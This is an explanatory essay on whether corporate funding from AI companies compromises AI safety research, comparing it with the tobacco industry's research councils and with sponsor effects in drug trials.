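# Is AI safety research independent when the AI companies help pay for it?

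## How company money could affect safety research

On May 5, 2026, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests chatbots and other AI products for risks to children. The institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, as well as charities and wealthy individuals. Common Sense Media acknowledges on the institute's website that "Some of our funders make AI products that we test."

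In corporate co-funding, a company pays part of the cost of research, and governments, charities or other companies pay the rest. The practice is common in AI safety research, the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the most capable general models, help pay for academic studies and for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. They also support some third-party evaluators, outside organizations that test a company's system or check its safety claims. Some of the support comes as model credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in these credits to a British biosecurity initiative (Reuters, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026). The government's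 contribution included £100 million for a laboratory and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens.

Co-funding exists mostly because the companies have resources that researchers need. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or roughly $49 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Using the same stock-market filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the company had about $131 billion on hand (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Public budgets are much smaller. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will receive about $10 million in 2026, The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which would cover about five hours of Anthropic's computing bill. Britain's AI Security Institute,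 one of the best-funded government bodies of its kind, has £360 million in funding, enough for about ten days of that bill. The British government has since promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In the United States, overall federal spending on scientific research will probably fall in 2027, Kovac reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

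Computing power affects the quality of tests as well as their number. The British institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget evaluations can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Access is even harder to get than computing power. The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, when no other government body outside the United States could, but The New York Times found that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. The institute has no regulatory power to demand this information.

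### Three questions to ask of every case

Asking whether company money "compromises" research runs several worries together. An arrangement can look fine on one of them and poor on another, so it helps to ask about each separately:

1. Does the money change what researchers find? The worry here is a funding effect, the tendency of research paid for by a company to reach conclusions that favour that company more often than other research does. Investigators can look for one by comparing company-funded studies with other studies of the same subject.
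2. Does the money change which topics researchers study? By picking which people, methods or subjects to support, a funder can tilt a whole body of research without altering a single result. This is a selection effect, and no amount of checking individual papers will reveal it.
3. Does the money change researchers' willingness to criticize the company that pays? An evaluator might report every test score honestly and still keep quiet when its funder lobbies against a safety law. Silence leaves few traces, which makes this the hardest of the three to study.

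### Where a company can act

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how technology companies can influence research. The paper, by two biologists, a philosopher of science and an information scientist, argues that companies can shape science at nearly every step, typically without committing fraud or breaking any law.

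A company's influence on research begins with its choice of whom to fund. Suppose ten laboratories study whether chatbots harm teenagers. Five run two-week experiments, which rarely detect slow harms, while the other five follow teenagers for years. If a company funds only the laboratories with short experiments, they will publish more, get better jobs and eventually become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else's work, without the company asking them for anything. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from heart medicine, where drug companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to find that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, though all of those scientists may have been sincere.

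A funder can also choose the research question. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but studying it draws attention away from sugar. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage users from sharing false posts. That research focuses on changing users' behavior rather than the design of the product. The choice of what to measure also matters. When Twitter's researchers tested crowd-written fact-checks, they measured sharing only after a note had appeared on a post, and they found a meaningful drop. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so counting all of it would have led to a very different conclusion.

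A company that controls the data, or the model itself, can influence even researchers it does not pay. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. After they had produced several papers, it emerged that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate. They are more critical of a later project in which Meta gives four laboratories data on teenage users but forbids them to request the specific content those teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, against 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside laboratories cannot look for that effect. AI evaluators depend on companies in a similar way whenever a company decides which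 version of a model they can test, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off.

Many companies ask to review drafts before publication, usually to protect private or commercially sensitive information. This review can be harmless, but it also lets the company see the results early and gives it a chance to delay or drop the project. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a review was harmless. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company deleting and editing evidence of harm to children who used its virtual-reality products. Meta answered that any such deletions would have protected the privacy of minors. That dispute concerned internal research, where a company has the most control, but a company can make the same privacy argument to an outside team that has signed a data-use agreement.

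Companies can also benefit from the publicity that research brings. Meta has published research suggesting that Facebook helps people cope with grief, live longer and turn out to vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may well be true, but complain that they know of no published Facebook research on a failed attempt to reduce hate speech, though some of the company's attempts have presumably failed. Working with respected outsiders also earns a company goodwill, whatever the research finds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call a partnership that exists mainly for this kind of benefit "performative collaboration".

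Finally, a company can influence researchers without making any threat, because they know it could fund their next project, renew their access or hire them. Below the senior ranks, staff at Britain's AI Security Institute earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. Some will presumably go back. Bak-Coleman (2026) traces moves between companies, charities and evaluation groups in a later essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The examples include Page Hedley, the chief executive of the evaluation group Guidelight, who earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman does not allege that any result was slanted, and says the concern is the structure rather than anyone's intentions. Career histories in a small field are also weak evidence of deference, and people who have left a company are sometimes its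 best-informed critics.

### Why technology research may be more exposed

Technology companies can hide harms more easily than tobacco companies could, because they generate and hold most of the data that would reveal those harms. A tobacco company could hide its own studies, but it could not stop an epidemiologist from counting lung cancers among smokers. Technology products record what users do, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect the companies to notice problems earlier than most industries would, but non-disclosure agreements keep their scientists from talking about them. Independent researchers who collect data by other means take a legal risk. X, formerly Twitter, told some academics to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month.

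The imbalance in money is also very large. Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for the study of misinformation came to $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. The grants averaged about $67 million a year, or about 0.15% of Meta's 2024 spending. This comparison somewhat overstates the imbalance, since most of Meta's spending goes to building products and nobody outside the company knows how much goes to studying their effects on people.

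The rules are also looser than in medicine, which responded to past scandals with public registries of trials that make it harder to hide an unwelcome result. Journals that publish technology research seldom require registration, and they routinely waive the ethics-board approval that a university team would need. Authors often leave out their ties to companies. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who have received its awards or fellowships, but a database search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. Because one figure counts people and the other counts papers, they don't show how often authors conceal funding. Perhaps stronger evidence is that some authors disclosed company funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. Even reforms meant to make science more rigorous can favour companies. Journals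 prize huge samples and controlled experiments, and on a social network only the owner, or someone the owner has approved, can easily run such studies.

This is a persuasive account of how influence could work, but it does not measure how often influence happens. Its strongest examples concern one company, Meta, and several involve Meta's own internal research. Outsiders should find AI easier to study than social media, because anyone can question a public chatbot and publish the answers, while almost nobody outside Meta can reconstruct what a teenager saw on Instagram. This advantage disappears for unreleased models, training data and internal records, and it shrinks when research needs more computing power than a university can afford. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, argues that the growing need for data and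 computing power makes universities dependent on industry and therefore vulnerable.

### The usual safeguards

A firewall is a rule or body that keeps funders out of decisions about whom to fund, how to design a study and what to publish. The Youth AI Safety Institute claims to have one. Common Sense Media told CNN that the institute's funders will have no say in its operation or research, and the institute's conflict-of-interest policy keeps current employees and affiliates of funders off its advisory board. In November 2026, OpenAI described a similar firewall when it pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children. Under the network's charter, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and the findings will come out even if they are negative (OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*).

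Disclosure is a public statement of the ties that could sway a researcher, reviewer or evaluator. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 proposal on AI policy did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, one of whom was Meta's vice president of AI research. Non-cash support is also worth disclosing. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce includes free computing credits among the support it promises to make public (*Independence and Transparency Policy*).

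Recusal means stepping aside from a decision or an evaluation because of a conflict of interest. Some people remove the conflict instead. Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI Security Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, which turned out to cost him a great deal.

In pooled payment, companies pay into a common fund, and someone else chooses and pays the researcher or auditor. Several AI companies announced the $10 million AI Safety Fund through their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund pools money, but whether it fully fits this definition depends on how much say the companies have over the grants.

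None of these safeguards covers every point where a company can influence research. Rules that keep a company out of publication decisions do not help researchers it never funded, and even a perfectly run common fund cannot make a company give researchers access to its model.

### A conflict of interest is not the same as bias

A conflict of interest is a tie, such as money, a job or shares, that could sway a researcher's judgement. Bias occurs when the tie actually does sway it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's conflict of interest is visible in its list of funders, but finding out whether its ratings are biased takes more work.

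The Youth AI Safety Institute rates Claude, made by its funder Anthropic, a "moderate risk". It gives its worst rating, "unacceptable", to Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and to the AI features in Google Search. Neither xAI nor Google is on the published list of funders. Funding might explain the difference, but Common Sense Media has also rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk", as Tech Policy Press reported in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, and the OpenAI Foundation is a funder too. The Claude rating dates from March 2026, about six weeks before the institute opened, although discussions about money could have begun earlier. The products may also differ in how risky they are. Grok had drawn criticism early in the year for producing sexualized images of women and children. To find out whether funding affected the ratings, someone without that funding would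 have to apply the same tests to the same products and compare the scores.

Even that would answer only the question about findings. In January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged two competing California ballot measures on children and AI into one that both supported. An organization can rate a company's chatbot harshly and still hesitate to criticize the company's position on legislation when the two are political allies. Nothing suggests that Common Sense Media has held back in this way, but accurate ratings would not rule it out.

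Bak-Coleman applies a different standard to AI evaluators, who count as independent only if a reasonable outsider would see them as free from undue influence. By that standard, a conflict of interest does damage even if it never changes a result, because oversight doesn't work if the public distrusts it. This is a fair point about legitimacy, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular rating is wrong.

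### The case for accepting company money

Much of the case for company funding is that public budgets are so small that some studies would otherwise have no funder, leaving the companies to examine their own products. OpenAI made a similar argument when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK government. It said that no single organization can ensure that very advanced AI is safe, so people outside the leading companies should pursue their own ideas (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). Another argument is that companies that create a risk ought to bear some of the cost of studying it, and that taxpayers may reasonably object to paying the whole bill.

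Contact with companies also has scientific value. Despite their criticism, Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to separate industry and universities completely, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and gets their results into real products. Similarly, when testers at Britain's AI Security Institute break through a model's safeguards, they tell the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

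The main reply is more about which topics get funded than about what the research finds. *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that AI companies have an incentive to prefer ways of reducing risk that also improve their finances. A company might then readily fund research that makes its chatbot more reliable, but be much less willing to fund research on whether governments should limit the size of its next model. If so, the remedy is to add other funders, and this alone is not a reason for researchers to refuse the companies' money. Refusing it would not solve the problem of access either. Britain's institute has hundreds of millions of pounds in public money, but its researchers still do not know how the companies train the models the institute tests.

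## The tobacco industry's research council, 1954 to 1998

In 1954 the leading American cigarette makers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they said would pay independent scientists to find out whether smoking caused lung cancer. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research, and by 1994 it had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers. Historians know this case unusually well because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. On paper, the council had good safeguards against company influence. A board of respected scientists reviewed grant applications, and the council encouraged the researchers it funded to publish their results.

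The idea for the committee came from a public relations firm. After studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, the tobacco companies turned to Hill and Knowlton, whose head, John W. Hill, persuaded their chief executives that it was better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Hill's firm ran the committee for its first few years. A memo it prepared in 1954 gave the underlying purpose as "reassurance of the public", as Jon Cohen reported in Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996). At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the public health researcher David Michaels quoted the line "doubt is our product" from another industry memo and recalled that the industry also sent doctors a newsletter with stories such as "Lung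 Cancer Rare in Bald Men".

### What the ordinary grants paid for

Scientists on the advisory board said the companies left them alone. Manfred Karnovsky, a Harvard biochemist who served for ten years, told Science that undue pressure never came up. Peter Vogt, who studied cancer viruses, compared the board's reviewing to that of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Only a few members returned the magazine's calls, but researchers who received grants also widely said that the companies left them alone.

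At least one grant produced a result the industry disliked. In 1979 the epidemiologist Gary Friedman published a council-funded study showing that smokers had higher rates of heart disease than nonsmokers. The council did not block the paper, but it issued a press release saying the study had not suggested cause and effect. Friedman called the release inappropriate and said it would be difficult to accept the council's money again.

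Most of the council's grants had little obvious connection to the health effects of smoking. They paid for basic research on cancer genes, cell receptors and the immune system. Much of this research was excellent, but almost none of it was likely to embarrass cigarette makers.

This research was still useful to the companies as publicity. In 1990, R.J. Reynolds replied to a class of fifth graders who had written about the dangers of smoking. The company said that the industry had set up the council in "a sincere attempt" to find out about any harm, and that scientists still did not know what caused the diseases linked to smoking. The council's president, James Glenn, told Congress in 1994 that three of its grantees had later won Nobel Prizes. One was Harold Varmus, by then the director of NIH. He had taken the money in the 1980s because his laboratory was deeply in debt, and had not wanted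 the companies "laying claim to me". A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital concluded that the council had exploited scientists' reputations "without interfering directly with the research programs". The hospital then barred its researchers from taking the council's money.

### The special projects

Between 1966 and 1991, the council also paid for 139 "special projects", which tobacco companies and their lawyers chose without going through the scientific board. The projects cost about $18 million, equal to about 7% of the council's grants over its first forty years. In a 1992 opinion in a smoker's lawsuit, the federal judge H. Lee Sarokin wrote that the ordinary grants were generally unrelated to the main health questions, whereas the special projects were "directly relevant to the hazards of smoking". He concluded that the industry gave this work to lawyers because it thought attorney-client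 privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients, would let it keep bad results secret.

Ernest Pepples, the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1978 that some of the projects also aimed to find scientists "who might serve as industry witnesses in lawsuits". The health researcher Lisa Bero and colleagues studied the company's leaked papers and concluded in *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) that scientific merit had played little role in choosing outside research projects.

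The largest recipient was Theodor Sterling, an epidemiologist in Canada, who received $5.8 million. Critics said his work concentrated on factors other than smoke that might explain the link between smoking and disease. Sterling insisted the work was entirely independent and said he had had "no idea" until recently that lawyers were involved. That may well be true. The lawyers had no need to tell him what to find if they already knew what kind of question he liked to ask.

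In 1988, three companies created a similar body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, as evidence grew that passive smoking (breathing other people's smoke) harmed nonsmokers. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* compares the center's two kinds of grant. From 1989 to 1993, the center spent $11.2 million on projects that a scientific board had reviewed, and 70% of those projects studied pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It spent another $4 million on projects that tobacco executives had reviewed, and almost two-thirds of those concerned passive smoking. Both organizations seem to have had a real firewall, but it mostly protected research that posed little threat to the companies.

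Some of the research outside the firewall was unreliable. One study from the center concluded that good ventilation could keep indoor air clean despite moderate smoking, but a congressional subcommittee found that its data had been altered and fabricated. Another study, in Japan, supported the industry's criticisms of an influential 1981 paper that had linked passive smoking to lung cancer. A tobacco industry law firm managed the project, and an industry consultant published it as sole author. The paper disclosed "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry", but readers could not tell from this who had run the study. One of the original Japanese investigators, E. Yano, had kept the data and later showed that the published analysis left some of it out and that the full data changed the conclusion.

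The council closed under the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement between the major tobacco companies and 46 US states. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers. From the 1950s they had jointly denied a link between smoking and disease that they recognized in their own internal documents. They also "suppressed research", according to the ruling, as quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. The ruling barred American tobacco companies from recreating the council or any body with the same function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

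### Reviews of passive smoking

The internal documents show what the companies intended, but not how strongly industry ties were associated with different conclusions in print. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) provides the best evidence on that question. It examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors scored each article's quality and coded whether it concluded that passive smoking was harmful, without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written the article. One of the study's authors also coded the conclusions. Barnes and Bero counted review authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

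In all, 39 of the 106 reviews (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and affiliated authors wrote 29 of those 39. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) adds the totals for each group, which give the full breakdown:

| Authors | Not harmful | Harmful or other conclusion | Share concluding "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 29 | 2 | 94% |
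| Not affiliated | 10 | 65 | 13% |

Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as the others to conclude that passive smoking was harmless (94% against 13%). Barnes and Bero calculated an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5) after adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94 before adjustment. The BMJ made the common mistake of reading the adjusted odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities, and reported that affiliated authors were 88 times more likely to find no harm.

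That is still a huge difference, especially since the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded in 1986 that passive smoking causes disease. The study cannot show whether the money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out people who already doubted the evidence. Its definition of affiliation also covers people who took part in sponsored activities as well as those who received grants.

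Affiliation was also the only factor that predicted a review's conclusion. Barnes and Bero found no association between a review's quality and its conclusion, but their estimate was so imprecise (an odds ratio anywhere from below 0.1 to 67.5) that they could easily have missed one. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so readers could not have relied much on disclosure.

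### How funding can mislead without corrupting anyone

To illustrate the selection effect, suppose ten groups of scientists each run ten studies of a harmful product. Five groups use a method that detects the harm 80% of the time, and the other five use one that detects it 20% of the time. The first five groups find harm in 40 of their 50 studies and the others find it in 10 of theirs, so 50 of the 100 studies report harm.

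Now a company gives the groups with the less sensitive method enough money to triple their output. They run 150 studies and find harm in 30. Altogether, 70 of 200 studies (35%) now report harm. Someone who only counts studies will think the product is probably safe, even though no scientist has changed a method, hidden a result or written anything untrue.

The effect can also continue after the funding ends. Young scientists might learn their methods from whoever publishes most, so that three-quarters of the next generation use the less sensitive method. Only 35% of new studies would then report harm, even if the company stopped paying and every group returned to its normal output. If the company kept tripling the output of the groups it prefers, the share would fall to 26%. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner simulated this kind of industrial selection in a 2017 paper.

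Holman and Bruner's model concerns which scientists do the research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a different model to show that a company can also mislead people by choosing which results they see. Scientists in this model try to work out which of two actions is better. Each one tests the action that currently looks better, shares the results with others in a network and updates their beliefs. Policymakers run no tests and rely on what others tell them. A propagandist passes them real results that happen to favour the worse action. The policymakers can end up believing that the worse action is better, even while the scientists agree on the right one. The propagandist doesn't have to fund any research, because some honest studies will favour the worse action by chance.

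Small studies make it much easier for a company to get favourable results to publicize. Suppose a harmful product does worse than a safe alternative in 60% of comparisons. A study of five comparisons will favour the harmful product about 32% of the time, but a study of 25 will favour it only about 15% of the time. With money for 100 comparisons, a company could run 20 small studies and expect about six favourable results, or run four larger ones and expect fewer than one.

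Models this simple can't be used to estimate how often real fields go wrong. They also leave out the possibility that readers will correct for the problem. In the example of the ten groups, a careful reviewer who knew that one method misses most harms would give less weight to studies that used it, and the company's money would have little effect. The danger is greatest when nobody yet knows which method is better, as often happens in a young field.

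### Where the comparison with AI companies is weak

Cigarette makers concealed a harm that they knew about. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes how their internal documents showed they had long known that their products were addictive and caused cancer. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI companies can also use safety research to improve their products, whereas cigarette makers had little use for more evidence that smoking kills.

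These differences are a good reason not to assume by default that AI companies are committing deliberate fraud, but they are much weaker evidence against a selection effect, which can occur without secrets or bad intentions. A company can speak openly about future catastrophes and still prefer to fund research that doesn't threaten the product it sells today.

Outsiders also have much more evidence about the tobacco industry than about AI companies. In 1996, after some tobacco documents had leaked but before the 1998 settlement released millions more, respected scientists were still defending the council in good faith. Outsiders have no comparable archive from AI companies, so the fact that no memo like Pepples's has surfaced is weak evidence that none exists.

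### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Individual companies continued to fund scientists after the 1998 settlement, and *Old ways, new means* examines the programmes that replaced the joint bodies. Philip Morris started one in 2000 that was structured much like the Center for Indoor Air Research, including an anonymous internal committee that approved projects. Bero notes that three of the programme's six advisory board members had earlier ties to the center.

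A much larger effort followed in September 2017, when Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation said it was independent of the company. Its president, Derek Yach, had helped develop the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The WHO nevertheless announced within weeks that it would not work with the foundation, and urged governments and the public health community not to either. In January 2018, the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said they would not take the foundation's money.

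The foundation's research had barely begun, so its quality had little to do with the refusals. The World Health Organization objected that Philip Morris International still sold cigarettes and still opposed policies that reduce smoking, such as higher taxes and graphic warnings. It saw this as a basic conflict of interest and thought the company could use research partnerships to look like part of the solution, as the industry had done before. The choice of topics was also a concern. The foundation put much of its effort into helping smokers switch to less harmful nicotine products, a legitimate subject but also a growing business for Philip Morris International. But four of the 17 new grants it paid in 2021 fell outside health and science research, including two for agriculture and livelihoods in Malawi, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees*.

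Refusing tobacco money may mean losing some good research. When two American lung journals stopped considering tobacco-funded papers in 1995, the BMJ's editors called the policy "misguided" and warned that suppressing studies would bias the literature. But the BMJ has refused such papers since 2013, according to the reference work Tobacco in Australia. In 2023 the foundation took a final grant from Philip Morris International and said it would accept no more funding from the tobacco industry.

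## Drug trials paid for by the drug's maker

Barnes and Bero could not tell whether tobacco money had changed reviewers' minds or had gone to people who already doubted the evidence. Researchers can get closer to an answer in medicine, because drug companies and other funders often test the same drugs in similar ways, and there are many trials to compare. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), by the economist Tamar Oostrom, reports that a late-stage trial costs about $35 million on average and that companies pay for an estimated 70% of all trials.

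### The Cochrane review

The broadest evidence of a funding effect comes from Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical research. Its 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, gathered 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

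Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies to find the same. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). In an earlier version of the review, based on 48 papers, the first ratio was 1.24, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show whether company-funded studies differed from others.

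Lundh and colleagues also checked whether company-funded studies were of lower quality. They found no difference from other studies on the usual signs of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they kept track of them. The exception was blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which drug, and there the company-funded studies did better. So a reader who checked each study's methods would not have found the source of the gap.

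Company-funded trials tend to favour the company's own drug over a rival's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* reviewed such trials of schizophrenia drugs. The three results in its title cannot all be true if "beats" means the same thing each time. A later trial without industry involvement assigned 3,067 patients to seven drugs (Psychiatric News, *Are antipsychotics equally effective for acute schizophrenia*). It found that olanzapine and risperidone both reduced symptoms more than quetiapine did (Freudenreich, 2026, *Schizophrenia*).

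Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, found the same pattern in 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Results did not clearly differ between industry-funded trials and the others. But among the 95 industry-funded trials, the odds of a result favouring the drug under test were about 20 times higher when its own maker had paid than when another company had (95% confidence interval 4 to 93). An average across all companies can hide a funding effect if the companies want opposite results.

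### Do companies just pick better drugs?

Companies could get favourable results without any bias if they choose well which drugs to test, and they have good reason not to spend $35 million on one they expect to fail. Oostrom found that companies fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities do. Companies also test their drugs against weaker competitors. Cochrane's ratios can't separate the effect of either practice from bias.

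To get around this, Oostrom compared only trials that tested the same pair of drugs. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials that had other funding. Wyeth may have had good reason to expect Effexor to do well, but that can't explain the difference, because both groups of trials compared the same two drugs.

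Three trials are too few to prove anything, so Oostrom repeated the comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, all of them randomized and double-blind. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker had funded the trial or had certain other ties to it, such as an employee among the authors. Her figures for paroxetine, an antidepressant, show how the method works:

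| Trials comparing paroxetine with a placebo | Patients who improved on paroxetine | Patients who improved on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine sponsored | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Paroxetine not sponsored | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The sponsorship effect for paroxetine is the gap between the two differences, or 14 percentage points. Across all the drugs, the effect averaged 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much results vary). The typical drug was 0.35 standard deviations better than the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial, so sponsorship made a drug look about 49% more effective. The effect was larger, at 0.25 standard deviations, when Oostrom compared trials funded by different companies, as one would expect if each company shifts the result in favour of its own drug.

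This method assumes that sponsored and unsponsored trials were equally fair tests. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average, when a drug's results might still have been inflated by chance, but the effect was nearly as large (0.145) among trials published after the drug's approval. It fell to 0.10 when larger trials were given more weight, and for antipsychotics alone it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The method also works only where different sponsors have tested the same drug. In trials for children's neurological and psychiatric conditions, 73% of drugs had been studied only by companies or only by other funders, according to *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations*. This selection effect makes it impossible to compare company-funded trials of those drugs with trials funded by others.

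Oostrom traced most of the effect to unpublished trials. Sponsored drugs were more likely to appear in a published trial if they had done well, while results made little difference for unsponsored drugs. Adding the 77 unpublished trials she could find reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%, but many more were probably missing. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, her sample had results for only 23%, or about one in four. If each unpublished trial in her sample represented four trials, the effect would fall by about half. If every trial in the sample, published or not, represented four, and the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones she had found, the effect would fall by about 90%.

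Differences in trial design that Oostrom could measure, such as dose, length and the age of patients, explained 4% of the effect. That estimate is very uncertain, and the true share could be as high as 45%. Still, the missing trials help explain why Cochrane's quality checks found so little, since checking published trials for flaws doesn't reveal that others were never published.

Other research suggests a smaller effect. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) compared trials that reviewers had already grouped by medical question. Across 2,725 trials, company-funded ones exaggerated a treatment's benefit by about 5%, which could easily have been chance. The exaggeration was 12% in studies that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial, and studies of company funding alone found none. Lundh,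 the lead author of the Cochrane review, was also an author of this paper. A larger project by many of the same researchers covers 4,936 trials, and its preliminary estimate from part of the data is about 10% (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*).

If the 12% figure is right, control over a trial matters more than who funds it, which would support the use of firewalls. But the figure comes from a comparison of subgroups, and Nejstgaard and colleagues say it needs confirmation.

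Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* that researchers should abandon the idea of funding bias, because nobody has identified a clear mechanism for it and because the label stigmatizes private research for where it comes from. The point about stigma is fair for a single trial, since many company-funded trials are right. The point about mechanism is much harder to accept, because the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record one mechanism in detail.

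### How a trial can favour its sponsor

A company can make its drug look good by comparing it with a weak treatment. Of the 97 cancer drug approvals in the United States between 2013 and 2018, 16 relied on trials with a control treatment that guidelines did not recommend or that earlier evidence had shown to be inferior (*Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*). An AI company makes a similar choice when it picks the baseline model to compare with its new one.

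A trial can also favor the maker's drug by giving patients too little of a rival drug, which makes the rival look ineffective, or too much, which causes more side effects. Similarly, an evaluator who puts little effort into drawing out an AI model's abilities will make the model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

Companies can also set an easy target by running a noninferiority trial, which aims to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco, Manzoli and Rosso (2015) found that 55 of 57 company-funded trials of this or a similar kind got the result the company wanted. Some of that success is expected, because many drugs for the same illness are about equally good.

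A trial's result can depend as much on which patients are chosen as on which drug is tested. In 1996 an analysis without company sponsorship concluded that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Both findings could be true. Critics replied that the patients in Pfizer's trial were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keenest supporters did not expect it to help them.

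A trial's sponsor also decides what to measure. Of the 192 statin trials that Bero and colleagues examined, 189 measured only a stand-in for what patients care about, such as cholesterol levels, rather than heart attacks or deaths. AI researchers do something similar when they use a benchmark score as a stand-in for real-world harm. Almost every trial did this, whoever paid for it, so the choice of measure can't explain a gap between funders. But it shows how a whole field can settle on a measure that is cheap and convenient.

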